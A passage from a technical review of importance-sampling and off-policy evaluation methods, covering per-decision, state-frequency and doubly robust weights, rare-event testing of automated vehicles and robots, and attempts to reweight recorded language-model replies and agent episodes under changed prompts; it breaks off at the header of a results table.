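where ρₜ is the probability ratio for step t and rₜ is the part of the score earned there. As in the earlier example where only the first tool call mattered, leaving out the later ratios introduces no bias.

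The gain depends on when the score is settled. If the twenty-call agent earns a point for each call it handles well, the weight for the first point has only one factor, but the weight for the last has all twenty, so the last few points still make the estimate of the total unreliable. If a program checks the database only at the end, as in τ-bench, there may be no ratios to drop. An evaluator who counts irreversible errors can drop every ratio after the assistant deletes the wrong record, because the rest of the conversation can't change the outcome.

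Bossens and Thomas also drop ratios for states in which the choice of action hardly matters. The resulting bias is the covariance between the product of the dropped ratios and the remaining weighted outcome. They find these states either by estimating this covariance from the records or by fitting a model and checking that all actions have nearly the same predicted value.

Per-decision weights work for text because they require only the recorded probabilities up to each step. The tests by Bossens and Thomas rely on states that recur, so to use them on a shop assistant, an evaluator would have to group its steps into categories, such as greetings, and assume that word choice matters equally little at every step in a category.

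### Replacing products with state frequencies

Many different histories can lead to the same state, meaning a summary that contains everything relevant to what happens next. If so, the evaluator can replace the product of ratios with a single ratio of frequencies:

Σₜ rₜ × dₜ(sₜ, aₜ) / bₜ(sₜ, aₜ)

Here dₜ and bₜ are the probabilities of being in state sₜ and taking action aₜ at step t under the target and sampling distributions, respectively. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2020) shows that the ratio dₜ/bₜ is the average of the product ρ₁ × … × ρₜ over all sampled runs that reach the same state and action.

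In the twenty-call example, suppose the agent's score on each call depends only on whether that call fails, and the state includes that failure. The frequency ratio for the twentieth call is then 3 or 0.778, regardless of what happened in the first nineteen, and the mean squared weight falls from 1,560 to 1.444.

Using fewer factors in a weight does not always lower the variance. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill show this with three two-step examples, for which they calculate the exact variances.

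| Example | Whole-rollout weights | Per-decision weights | State-frequency weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.120 | 0.245 | 0.200 |
| b | 0.542 | 0.453 | 0.520 |
| c | 0.230 | 0.269 | 0.320 |

Whole-rollout weights are best in examples a and c, and per-decision weights are best in b. State-frequency weights are best in none of the three, and estimation error can't be the reason because their ratios are exact here. Replacing a product with its average reduces the variance of each step's term, but the estimate is a sum of these terms, and the replacement can stop their errors from cancelling. For example, if every run gains a point at step one and loses it at step two, the total is always 0, and whole-rollout weights give exactly 0. Per-decision weights multiply the gain by ρ₁ and the loss by ρ₁ρ₂, so the two no longer cancel.

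Liu, Bacon and Brunskill also prove sufficient conditions for the shorter weights not to increase variance. Per-decision weights have no higher variance than whole-rollout weights if, at every step, large weights tend to go with large weighted scores. This condition is plausible when the target agent favours high-scoring runs. State-frequency weights have no higher variance than per-decision weights if using them does not increase the covariances between steps.

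With per-decision weights, the variance still grows exponentially with the number of steps T, unless scores at later steps shrink fast enough to offset the growing products of weights. Weighting by state-frequency ratios instead keeps the variance from growing faster than T², if the ratios are known and stay bounded. Estimating the ratios adds error.

Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out the lowest error any estimator can achieve when later steps count for less in the score, by a discount factor γ. Suppose the rules for what happens next depend only on the current state and never change. The best achievable mean squared error then falls as 1/(NT) for N runs of length T, so each step counts as a separate observation, provided the runs forget their starting point and the frequency ratios are bounded. Their estimator achieves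 this by combining estimated frequency ratios with predicted future scores. It converges to the right answer if either the ratios or the predictions converge to their true values.

If what happens next can depend on the whole history, the best rate is 1/N, and it is achievable only when the two conditions are close. Kallus and Uehara show that no regular estimator, meaning one whose large-sample behaviour stays stable when the data change by undetectably small amounts, can avoid this problem. When runs have unlimited length and responses remain random, the bound on the error becomes infinite once the average log ratio per step reaches −log γ. With γ = 0.99, that is 0.01 nats, half of what the prompt edit added per token.

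State frequencies don't help if the state is the full text of a conversation. Only one history leads to each state, so averaging the product over the runs that reach it returns the same product, and the frequency ratio equals the per-decision weight. Using a shorter state for the shop assistant, such as the contents of the database, the customer's open requests and the last message, would introduce bias, because a language model reads the entire conversation and an early remark can affect a much later reply. The evaluator could not detect this bias from the weights.

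### Adding a predicted outcome

A doubly robust estimate starts with a prediction and uses the weights only to correct its errors. For a single decision in situation s, the formula is

V̂(s) + ρ [r − R̂(s, a)]

where R̂(s, a) is the predicted score for action a and V̂(s) is the average prediction over the actions the target agent would take. If the ratio is exact, a bad prediction causes no bias, because its average error cancels between the two terms. A good prediction makes the bracket small, so large weights do less damage. Jiang and Li extend this to several steps by working backwards from the end of the run:

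Vₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ [rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) predicts the total score from step t onwards. Setting every prediction to zero gives the per-decision estimate again. The predictor must be trained on different rollouts from those the formula is applied to. The evaluator can split the batch, train the predictor on one half and apply the formula to the other, then swap the halves.

The predictor helps only to the extent that outcomes are predictable. For the agent with one tool call per run, a perfect predictor gives an error probability of 2% when the tool works and 20% when it fails. With this predictor, reweighting 1,000 test runs from a 10% to a 30% failure rate gives an estimate as precise as one from 443 fresh rollouts, compared with 402 for the self-normalised estimate. The gain is small because most of the variance comes from whether a run with a failed tool ends in an error,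 which nobody can predict.

If the twenty-call agent makes an error exactly when eight or more calls fail, the number of failures determines the outcome, and a perfect predictor would give the true rate of 22.8% with no variance. But the evaluator has to learn this rule from test runs, and a batch of 1,000 will probably contain none with eight or more failures. The predictor would then learn that errors never happen, every correction would be zero, and the estimate would be 0%.

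Jiang and Li prove that perfect predictions remove only the variance from the agent's random actions. Random responses still contribute variance, multiplied by the square of all the ratios so far, so the total can still grow exponentially. They also show that no unbiased estimator can have lower variance in a tree-structured process, which *From Importance Sampling to Doubly Robust Policy Gradient* (2019) describes as one where only a single trajectory leads to each state. A conversation is such a process when the state is its full history. This minimum variance can be low if the tools are deterministic and the customer's replies are predictable, but in a long conversation with an unpredictable customer it can be too high for the estimate to be useful.

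Doubly robust estimation works with text because a predictor can estimate the outcome of a conversation it has never seen. For example, a language model could read the first half of a conversation and estimate the chance of an error. The theory does not establish how accurate these estimates would be, but later experiments with language models test this. For a new prompt, computing V̂ also requires sampling several possible replies at each recorded step and predicting the outcome of each, which adds computation beyond that needed for the shared batch.

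An evaluator can also clip the weights in a doubly robust estimate. *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage* derives clipping as the best trade-off between general bounds on the bias and variance. A threshold of zero leaves only the prediction, and an infinite threshold gives the standard doubly robust estimate. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) chooses the threshold that minimises a bound on the mean squared error. This threshold depends on the decision rule being evaluated, so a batch that serves 20 conditions would need 20 thresholds.

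With clipping, the prediction errors no longer cancel completely. For the 500-token prompt edit and a threshold of 32, the estimate would rely on the predictor for about 89% of deployment. The evaluator would then need some fresh rollouts under the new prompt to check how accurate the predictor is there.

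## Experiments with driving systems and simulated robots

Self-driving cars and simulated robots are easier to study by reweighting than agents that write text. Their actions are a few numbers or a choice from a short list, and their simulators can be fast enough for researchers to check a weighted estimate against millions of unweighted runs. Most of the experiments below date from 2016 to 2023. The driving tests vary the traffic around an unchanged agent.

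### Making dangerous traffic more common

Crashes are so rare in ordinary traffic that almost every simulation of it ends without one. Researchers therefore simulate more dangerous traffic and reweight the results to represent ordinary traffic. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, did this for a single manoeuvre, in which a slower car cuts in front of the test vehicle. The test vehicle was a model of cruise control and automatic braking, not a learned agent. Using data from 173,692 real lane changes, they altered the distributions of the gap between the cars and the time to collision (how long the cars would take to meet at their current speeds) at the moment of the cut-in. Each run's weight is the product of two density ratios, however long the run lasts.

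To estimate how often the vehicle would come dangerously close to the other car, Zhao and colleagues needed 364 weighted runs or 5,900 plain ones, about 16 times as many. Both estimates converged to the same rate. The main reduction they report, by a factor of 2,000 to 20,000, is in miles driven rather than runs. Real drivers in the data travelled 7.64 miles between cut-ins, while a simulation starts at the cut-in and covers about 0.045 miles. For this event, the number of miles fell by a factor of 2,770. Skipping the uneventful driving contributed a factor of about 170, and reweighting contributed the remaining factor of 16.

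The 364 runs also don't include those used to find a good sampling distribution. Zhao and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which simulates a small batch, changes the sampling distribution to make runs like the dangerous ones more likely, and repeats. Ten rounds of 100 lane changes add at least 1,000 runs, so for a single estimate, the number of runs falls by a factor closer to four than 16.

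O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, tested two learned drivers on 2 km of simulated highway with five other cars. One driver relied mainly on lidar, a laser range sensor, and the other also used camera images. The researchers varied the cars' starting positions, directions and speeds, along with 404 parameters of the neural network that drives the other cars. The simulator draws all of these before a run starts, so each run has a single weight, and the probabilities of later events cancel out of it. A weight that depends on more than 400 variables can still become unstable, so the researchers let their search for a sampling distribution move the mean of each network parameter by at most 0.01.

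The table shows how many runs per million of the lidar driver had a time to collision below each threshold, with standard errors.

| Threshold (seconds) | 1.3 million plain runs | 100,000 weighted runs | 100,000 plain runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14 |
| 0.15 | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66 ± 15 | 100 ± 32 |
| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

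O'Kelly and colleagues optimised the sampling distribution for a threshold of 0.14. Reweighting roughly halves the standard error at 0.15 but does not reduce it at 0.20, where the event is about 150 times more common than at 0.14. Again, a batch designed to estimate one average is mediocre for estimating another, even though only the definition of danger has changed.

Three of the four weighted estimates are below those from the largest plain batch, one of them by 2.5 standard errors. For the camera-based driver, all four weighted estimates are 33% to 56% below those from an equal number of plain runs. The plain estimates are noisy and the four events overlap, so this could be chance. But the weighted estimates would also be low if the batch lacked some rare runs with large weights.

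The search for the lidar driver's sampling distribution took 500,000 runs. If O'Kelly and colleagues had made 600,000 plain runs instead of searching and then sampling, the standard error at 0.14 would have been about 4.5 per million, half that of the weighted estimate. The search for the camera-based driver's distribution took only 20,000 runs, so the method could save runs overall even in a single test. A long search is easier to justify if several tests use the resulting distribution.

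### Altering only the critical moments

Shuo Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, tested longer interactions with many cars. Every second, each car around the test vehicle picks one of 33 manoeuvres, with probabilities based on counts from real driving data. If every manoeuvre contributed a ratio to the weights, they would soon become useless.

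They solve this by altering one car at a time, and only at moments when that car could cause a crash. For each manoeuvre a car could make, they multiply its ordinary probability by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash, and they alter the car whose products have the largest sum. With probability ε that car behaves normally, and otherwise it picks a manoeuvre in proportion to these products. This is a form of mixture sampling, so no single ratio can exceed 1/ε, which is 2 when ε is 0.5.

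Each test covered 400 m and included, on average, about 95 manoeuvres by cars near the rule-based test vehicle. Only 1.6 of these had a ratio. For a second vehicle, trained by reinforcement learning, the figures were 87 and 1.3. The trained vehicle crashed in 4.6% of tests in the altered traffic, compared with about one in six million in ordinary traffic, so the average weight of a crash was about 3.5 millionths. The weighted crash rates matched those from unweighted runs in ordinary traffic to within the 30% precision that the researchers had set, both in total and for each of five types of crash.

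Altering only a few steps also helps when evaluating agents that call tools. Suppose an agent makes twenty calls, each of which fails 1% of the time. Only a failure of the call just before a refund can cause an error, and it does so half the time, so the true error rate is 0.5%. If the evaluator raises that one call's failure rate to 50%, 1,000 weighted runs are as informative as about 66,000 plain ones. But 1,000 runs are less informative than one plain run if the evaluator raises the rate to 50% for all twenty calls and includes every call's probability ratio in the weight.

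An evaluator has to know which moments are critical. Feng and colleagues identified them by predicting the test vehicle's behaviour with standard traffic models, rather than using the vehicle's own rules. A bad prediction makes the test less efficient but does not bias the estimate, because every ordinary manoeuvre still has a positive probability.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues replaced the hand-designed sampling rule with a neural network that learns when a nearby car should make a dangerous manoeuvre. The network's reward is higher when the weighted estimate has a lower variance. In a related training task, where the goal was to cause as many crashes as possible, 99.3% of the recorded steps were uncritical. Training on all the steps made no progress, but training on only the critical ones succeeded.

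The table gives the number of runs needed for the same precision in both sets of tests.

| Test | Weighted runs | Plain runs | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues (2021), rule-based vehicle | 87,400 | 43.9 million | about 500 times |
| Feng and colleagues (2021), trained vehicle | 23,200 | 141 million | about 6,000 times |
| Feng and colleagues (2023), two-lane highway | 91,000 | 190 million | about 2,100 times |
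| Feng and colleagues (2023), German roundabout | 3,760 | 8.9 million | about 2,400 times |

These savings are rough estimates. When the 2021 team repeated the trained vehicle's test ten times with each of three values of ε, the average number of weighted runs ranged from 2,270 to 9,400, far below the 23,200 in the table. All these tests also count runs only until the estimated precision reaches 30%, so they risk stopping too early, as described above.

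In a stronger check during the 2023 tests, the team compared 3.15 million weighted runs with 234 million plain ones. The two sets had matching rates for each type of crash and matching distributions of impact speed and near misses. The team also found that training the network on traffic it generated itself failed this kind of check. Crashes became much more frequent during training, but the resulting weighted estimates were too low, since a batch with many crashes can still lack the ones that matter most in ordinary traffic.

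### One batch for several regions

All four driving studies weight their runs back to one target at a time. O'Kelly and colleagues report similar gains for different traffic distributions, but they did not reuse one batch for all of them. The 2023 team came closer by testing a second vehicle in the traffic it had trained for the first. Without retraining the traffic, this was still about 1,000 times faster than plain testing. The team reused only the sampling distribution, because a different vehicle reacts differently and needs new runs.

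*Transfer Importance Sampling* (2022) is about testing automated vehicles in several setups, and *Traffic Risk Environment Impact Analysis and Complexity Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists the transfer of results between regions as a benefit of scenario-based testing. Neither point shows how well one batch of runs can estimate crash rates for several regions, but the designs above allow a rough calculation.

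Zhao and colleagues' lane changes would be easy to reuse for another region. The evaluator would keep the denominator of each weight and put the new region's densities for the gap and the time to collision in the numerator. Zhao and colleagues modelled the reciprocal of the time to collision with an exponential distribution, and in the danger-zone test they sampled it almost exactly as in ordinary traffic. If the reciprocal's average were 20% higher in the new region, this variable would multiply the mean squared weight by only 1.04, and if it were 50% higher, by 1.33. If the average doubled, the factor would be infinite, or at least very large once the evaluator cut off physically impossible values.

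The multi-car tests would be much harder to reuse for a region where drivers behave a little differently all the time. Each weight in these tests is a product of only a few ratios, because about 98% of the manoeuvres have the same probabilities in the test as in the target. In the new region, every manoeuvre would need a ratio. If each of the 95 manoeuvres in a 400 m test added 0.02 nats to the average log weight, as each token did in the earlier prompt example, the total would be 1.9 nats. That would multiply the mean squared weight by about 45 if the sum of the log ratios is roughly normal. The 2023 team also simulated trips of 25 km, for which the total would be about 118 nats, far too much for any batch.

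O'Kelly and colleagues' simulator draws a driving style once, at the start, so the weight does not grow with the length of the trip. This applies to regional driving styles if they can be described as different distributions over the network's parameters. The two distributions would still have to overlap, which is hard to achieve with 404 parameters.

### Estimating how the surroundings changed

In the driving tests, the researchers set the probabilities themselves. Katdare and colleagues instead estimated the ratios from recorded transitions, some from a simulator and some from the new setting. Each transition consisted of a state, an action and the next state. They then used the ratios to weight simulated runs.

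Katdare and colleagues first tested their method on a grid where an agent slips in 30% of moves in the simulator and 10% in the new setting. The exact ratios are therefore 1.29 for a normal move and 0.33 for a slip. The estimated ratios worked well for all three decision rules tested, over up to 200 steps, and sometimes gave better results than the exact ratios. Katdare and colleagues suggest this happened because their method did not force the estimated weights to average one. Variance may be another reason. The average log ratio is 0.116 nats per step, so using exact weights over 200 steps would require about 13 billion runs. A neural network may smooth out the most extreme ratios, which would have an effect similar to clipping.

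The second test, a pole balanced on a moving cart, comes closest to evaluating one agent under several conditions. The simulator had a gravity of 10 m/s², and the targets had 7.5, 10, 12.5 and 15. The estimates were close to the true performance over 100 steps but became less accurate as gravity moved away from 10. Each target needed its own recorded transitions and estimated ratios.

Exact reweighting does not easily explain the good results at other gravities. In the standard version of this task, the cart's motion is deterministic, so changing gravity changes the next state that follows from a given state and action. Each simulated transition would then have an exact weight of 0, as in the earlier example of a tool that switches to a new data format. The fitted ratios may work here because similar next states usually lead to similar scores. This seems less likely to hold for text, where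 changing one word in an error message can change what an agent does next.

Katdare and colleagues also tested reweighting on a real robot arm, where the controller's true average score was −0.911. The simulator predicted −1.181, an error of 30%, and reweighting changed this to −1.095, an error of 20%. This improvement is smaller than the standard deviation they report for either estimate. They measured the true score with 50 runs on the arm, which gave a standard deviation of only 0.016. Testing one controller directly was therefore practical and far more precise. Reweighting would make more sense if one set of robot data were used to evaluate many controllers.

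Grover and colleagues used a similar method in 2019 to correct a learned simulator. They recorded runs of one controller for each of three simulated robots, trained a neural network to predict the robot's next state, and ran a second, better-trained controller in this simulator. A classifier then estimated how much more or less likely each predicted transition was under the robot's true physics than in the simulator. Each estimate of the second controller's performance used 100 runs of 100 steps.

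| Robot | Variables in its state | True score | Learned simulator | With whole-run weights | With single-step weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 36.7 | 100.4 | 25.7 | 19.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 241.7 | 204.0 | 217.8 | 229.1 |
| HumanoidStandup | 376 | 14,170 | 8,417 | 9,372 | 10,612 |

Grover and colleagues report that whole-run weights halved the typical error on average. Based on the average scores in the table, the reduction was 83% for the swimmer, 37% for the cheetah and 17% for the humanoid. The method helped least with the humanoid, whose state had by far the most variables, but three robots are too few to establish a trend.

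The last column weights each step's score by that step's ratio alone, ignoring the ratios from earlier steps. This is biased in general, because differences at earlier steps affect which states the robot reaches. But it was more accurate for two of the three robots, including the humanoid, so leaving out ratios can be worthwhile even without a theoretical guarantee. Learned simulators have since become an alternative to weighting for language-model agents, as in Liu and colleagues' 2026 method.

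### Changing the agent instead

When the surroundings stay fixed and the agent changes, the weights depend only on the agent's action probabilities. Peshkin and Shelton showed in 2002 how one collection of runs could then estimate the performance of a family of decision rules. If the agent's action depends only on its latest observation, the evaluator can store counts of how often each action followed each observation instead of the full record. The evaluator then raises the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one to the power of that count.

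An example from Peshkin and Shelton shows that small weights do not guarantee a good estimate. An agent chooses between two actions, and every rule in the family picks each action with a probability between 10% and 90%, so no weight can exceed 9. The first action usually scores −10 but scores 1,090 about 1 time in 100, for an average of 1, while the second always scores 0. Until the batch contains the rare high score, the first action looks worse under every rule. Peshkin and Shelton found that the true values became apparent only after about 100 samples. The effective sample size could be high throughout, because it is calculated from the weights and not the outcomes.

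In Katdare and colleagues' grid and cart tests, off-policy weights worked well when the new decision rule was close to the one that had produced the records, but became unreliable as the two rules became more different. They also cite a 2019 comparison of off-policy estimators by Voloshin and colleagues for the point that the variance of these weights can grow exponentially with the number of steps in a run.

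Bossens and Thomas give a bound on how quickly the standard error can grow with the length of a run. If the total score lies between 0 and 1 and no action's ratio exceeds ρ, the standard error from n runs of T steps is at most ρᵀ / (2√n). With 1,000 runs and ρ = 1.05, the bound is 2.08 for 100 steps, which is useless for a score between 0 and 1. If the evaluator can drop the ratios for 80 of those steps, the bound falls to 0.04. The actual error may be much smaller in both cases.

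In tests on four tasks, Bossens and Thomas found that dropping the ratios for states where the choice of action hardly matters consistently reduced variance and improved accuracy. They applied this to six kinds of estimator, including per-decision, doubly robust and state-frequency ones. The choice of which steps to weight therefore also affects estimates for changed agents.

### What carries over to agents that write text

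The driving results apply most directly to changes in an agent's surroundings. The weights don't depend on the vehicle's action probabilities, so the same method works for a set of braking rules and for a neural network that reads camera images. It should work equally well for a language model behind a closed interface if the evaluator controls the tool faults or the mix of simulated customers. For example, the evaluator could make faults more common just before irreversible actions without changing the fault rate for other calls.

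Critical moments may be harder to find in text than in driving. Feng and colleagues (2021) report that 91.5% of the people killed in US traffic crashes in 2018 died in crashes involving only one or two vehicles, and that most crashes develop quickly. An assistant, by contrast, may misread a request in its first message and act on the mistake thirty turns later. If the evaluator alters only the last few tool responses, the batch may contain few errors of this kind, and the weights will not make the estimate more precise for them.

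The checks are also much more expensive for language-model agents. At about $2 per rollout, the average on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the 234 million plain runs of the 2023 driving study would cost $468 million. Evaluators will usually have to check a weighted estimate against a few hundred fresh rollouts. That many can reveal a large error in the estimate for a common outcome, but they provide little evidence about an event that happens once in a million runs.

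The driving tests provide no evidence about a new system prompt, which changes the agent's own action probabilities. The tests with changed decision rules are the closest comparison, but their agents choose from a few actions or set a few motor forces at each step, while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands. Measuring how far a prompt edit moves these probabilities requires tests on language models.

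## Experiments with language models: recorded replies and agent episodes

Small changes in token probabilities under a new system prompt can multiply into very uneven weights. Landesberg and Narayan measured this for ordinary chat replies in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a standard system prompt and had it answer 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people talk to anonymous language models. They used these recorded replies to estimate how well four other configurations would do. One was an identical copy run with a different random seed. The others were the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a configuration designed to give confusing, low-quality answers.

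To check the estimates, Landesberg and Narayan also ran the four configurations on every prompt. They had GPT-5 score all the replies and treated its average scores as the truth. A much smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, also scored them, at about a sixteenth of the price. They then fitted a curve that predicts GPT-5's scores from GPT-4.1 nano's, which they call calibration. The table shows how often each method ranked two configurations correctly and how often it picked the best of the five. The figures are averages over 1,250 runs with varying sample sizes and amounts of GPT-5 grading.

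| Method | Needs fresh replies | Pairs in the right order | Best configuration found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | No | 50% | 20% |
| Self-normalised weights | No | 38% | 9% |
| Stabilised weights | No | 47% | 19% |
| Fresh replies, cheap scores as they are | Yes | 91% | 80% |
| Fresh replies, calibrated scores | Yes | 94% | 90% |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | Yes | 78% | 46% |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights | Yes | 94% | 88% |

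Reweighting the recorded replies did no better than guessing. The self-normalised estimate did worse than chance, possibly because all the runs drew on the same recorded replies, so a few replies with huge weights could push many runs in the same wrong direction. Combining the weights with fresh replies in a doubly robust estimate was no better than using fresh replies alone. Raw weights made the rankings much worse, and stabilised weights left them about the same.

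The best method had a new reply from every configuration to every prompt, so the methods were not compared at equal cost. Chat replies are cheap to generate, and the paper's cost comparison counts only the grading. For 5,000 prompts and five configurations, grading cost $4.05 with calibration and $55 with GPT-5 grading everything. At $2 per agent rollout, fresh runs of four new configurations on 5,000 prompts would cost another $40,000. The experiment is strong evidence that these weights were inaccurate, but it doesn't show how much an evaluator of agents should pay to avoid using them.

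### Why a higher effective sample size did not help

The raw weights for the three changed configurations were almost useless. For the new system prompt, the effective sample size was 0.6% of the 4,961 replies, or about 30. Stabilising the weights raised the effective sample size to 95%, but the rankings stayed near chance.

| Target configuration | Effective sample size, raw | Effective sample size, stabilised | Recorded replies typical of the target |
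|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Different system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

The stabilising procedure replaces the weights with smoothed versions that only rise, or only fall, as the cheap judge's score increases. It then blends these versions, optionally with equal weights, to minimise the variance of the estimate. By default it also caps the variance of the weights at 1. The effective sample size, as a share of the batch, is 1 / (1 + variance), so the cap guarantees at least 50% for any data.

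Stabilising the weights makes them more equal but doesn't necessarily make the estimate more accurate. Equal weights give the average score of the recorded replies, which is right only if the new configuration does as well as the old one. The unhelpful configuration scores about 0.48 by Landesberg and Narayan's corrected estimate, while the others score about 0.75. An effective sample size of 84.6% means that the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.43. A weighted average can differ from the unweighted one by at most the standard deviation of the weights times that of the scores. Scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.75 have a standard deviation of at most about 0.43. The stabilised estimate for the unhelpful configuration therefore can't fall below about 0.57, and with realistic scores it would stay closer to 0.75.

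This also explains why stabilised weights had a typical error of only 0.025 when the unhelpful configuration was left out, compared with 0.022 for fresh replies with calibrated scores. The other configurations have similar averages, so an estimate that stays near the recorded average is always close to the correct value, but it gives very little information about which configuration is better.

### Errors in the log-probabilities

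For the identical copy, every reply should have had a weight of exactly 1, making the effective sample size 100%. It was 26%, so something was wrong with the log-probabilities.

Landesberg and Narayan had each model score the recorded tokens, a procedure called teacher forcing. For the identical copy, this meant scoring the same text twice with the same model and prompt. The two scores differed, and the researchers suggest several reasons, including rounding, random variation in the hosting service and mismatches in how the software splits text into tokens.

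The errors need not be large to do this much damage. If the errors in the log weights are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the effective sample size falls to exp(−s²) of the batch. A figure of 26% corresponds to an s of about 1.16 nats for the whole reply. For a reply of 300 tokens with independent errors, that is only about 0.07 nats per token. (The actual weights had more extreme values than a normal distribution would give, so this is a rough guide.)

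Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, report a similar mismatch in reinforcement learning of language models when one program generates rollouts and another updates the model. Even when both programs use the same version of the model, they can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, which keeps the effective sample size below the batch size.

Faulty log-probabilities probably don't explain all of the drop for the new system prompt. If the scoring errors are as large as for the identical copy and independent of the true weights, the mean squared weights multiply, so the prompt change alone would leave an effective sample size of 0.6 / 26.2, or about 2.3%. Even with perfect log-probabilities, the 4,961 replies would then be equivalent to only about 114 fresh ones. This figure may be too high, since effective sample sizes computed from a batch are often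 overestimates when the weights are very uneven. But scoring errors may be larger for text that is improbable under the new configuration, and then the overlap would be better than this calculation suggests. Landesberg and Narayan conclude that they cannot cleanly separate the two causes.

An evaluator can check for scoring errors before trying any new prompt by scoring the recorded rollouts twice under the old prompt. Weights that differ much from 1 mean the log-probabilities are too unreliable to use. Generating and scoring the text with the same software on the evaluator's own hardware should help. When Landesberg and Narayan did their experiment, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not support teacher forcing for chat models, and Fireworks AI was the only host of open models where they found it reliable.

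### Poor overlap and the coverage bound

Landesberg and Narayan also measure overlap directly. They call a recorded reply typical of the target if its average log-probability per token, under the target, is high enough to place it among the top 90% of the target's own replies. By this standard, 49% of recorded replies were typical for the new system prompt and 19% for the larger model. They recommend relying on recorded replies only if the share is at least 70%, which only the identical copy achieved.

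A lower bound on the standard error connects this share to precision:

standard error ≥ σ × (α / √β) × √(1 + χ²) / √n

α is the share of the target's replies that are typical, which is 90% by definition, and β is the share of recorded replies that are typical of the target. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how much the target's distribution over typical replies differs from the recording configuration's. If the same grader scored each typical reply repeatedly, each reply's scores would have a standard deviation, and σ is the smallest of these.

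The bound holds whatever weights an evaluator computes, but it is less informative about coverage than the paper suggests. For the new system prompt, α / √β is 0.9 / √0.494, or 1.28, and for the larger model it is 2.06. Landesberg and Narayan report that limited overlap multiplies the standard error by about 61 for the new prompt and 24 for the larger model. If those figures are the product of the two terms in the formula, nearly all of the increase comes from uneven weights within the typical group. The new prompt has the best coverage of the three changed configurations but also the largest loss of precision.

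This makes sense for long replies. A difference of 0.05 nats per token hardly changes a reply's average log-probability, so the reply can easily count as typical under both prompts. Over 300 tokens, however, the difference adds up to 15 nats, which changes the weight by a factor of more than three million. An evaluator who finds that half the recorded replies are typical of the target still needs to check the weights.

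The bound also depends on noise in the grading. If a program always gives the same reply the same score, σ is 0 and so is the bound, even when the overlap is poor. GPT-5's scores were somewhat random, but the researchers scored each reply only once, so σ is unknown. The coverage measure also has problems with log-probabilities. For the identical copy, 90% of the recorded replies should have been typical, but only 80% were.

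### How the log ratio grows along a reply

The earlier prompt example assumed that each token adds 0.02 nats to the average log weight, but the rate may not be constant over long replies. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) had two small language models solve maths problems, then computed the log-probability of each solution with and without the question in the prompt. Removing the question is a drastic edit, but the comparison shows how much each part of a reply contributes to the log ratio.

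It rose steeply at first and then flattened. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the first 260 tokens contained 90% of the total on one set of problems, and the first 340 did so on another. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 writes much longer solutions, but its first 299 tokens contained 95% of the total. The median solution reached that share after about 5% of its length.

A likely reason is that the opening of a solution already shows what the problem is, so the model can predict the rest without seeing the question. Repetition also contributes, since about a fifth of the solutions ended in a loop of repeated text. For Qwen, the mean absolute log ratio per token fell from 0.10 nats before the loop to 0.001 inside it.

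If prompt edits behave the same way, reweighting long replies may take fewer rollouts than the per-token calculation suggests. An edit that adds 0.02 nats per token to the first 300 tokens and nothing afterwards has a divergence D of 6 nats, so the exp(D) threshold is about 400 rollouts, even if the reply runs to 2,000 tokens. If the edit added 0.02 nats to every token, D would be 40 nats. But an instruction to be more formal could affect every sentence, and Jiang and colleagues did not test edits of this kind. They also generated replies by always taking the most probable token, so their figures are not averages over randomly sampled replies. An evaluator should measure the log ratio on whole replies under the actual prompts instead of extrapolating from a few tokens.

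In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model story prompts that differed only in an added instruction about style, such as writing the scene as a news article. They wanted to estimate chi-squared divergences between distributions built from these prompts, but the ratios were too variable even though each story was only 64 tokens long, so they used the KL divergence instead. An evaluator may therefore be able to tell roughly how far apart two prompts are but not estimate the variance of the weights.

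### Agents that take many steps

Agent episodes involve more steps and more text. Liu and colleagues tested several estimators on four benchmarks, HotpotQA (questions that require several pieces of information), ScienceWorld (science tasks in a text-based world), ALFWorld (household tasks in a similar world) and WebShop (buying products from a simulated online shop). They recorded episodes from one set of models and tried to predict how well other, further-trained models would do. To vary the quality of the new agents, they made each one act at random with a probability of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% at each step.

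At a probability of 50%, the total log ratio for an episode had a maximum absolute value of 24 nats on HotpotQA, 18 on ScienceWorld, 35 on ALFWorld and 28 on WebShop. A log ratio of 35 nats is a factor of about 1.6 × 10¹⁵. D is an average, so these maximums do not give it directly. But the recorded sets contained only 256 to 744 episodes, and even 744 is fewer than exp(D) once D exceeds about 6.6 nats.

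Liu and colleagues judged each method by its rank correlation with the true scores. The correlation is 1 if the method puts the agents in the right order and −1 if it reverses the order. The table covers six comparisons.

| Method | Mean rank correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
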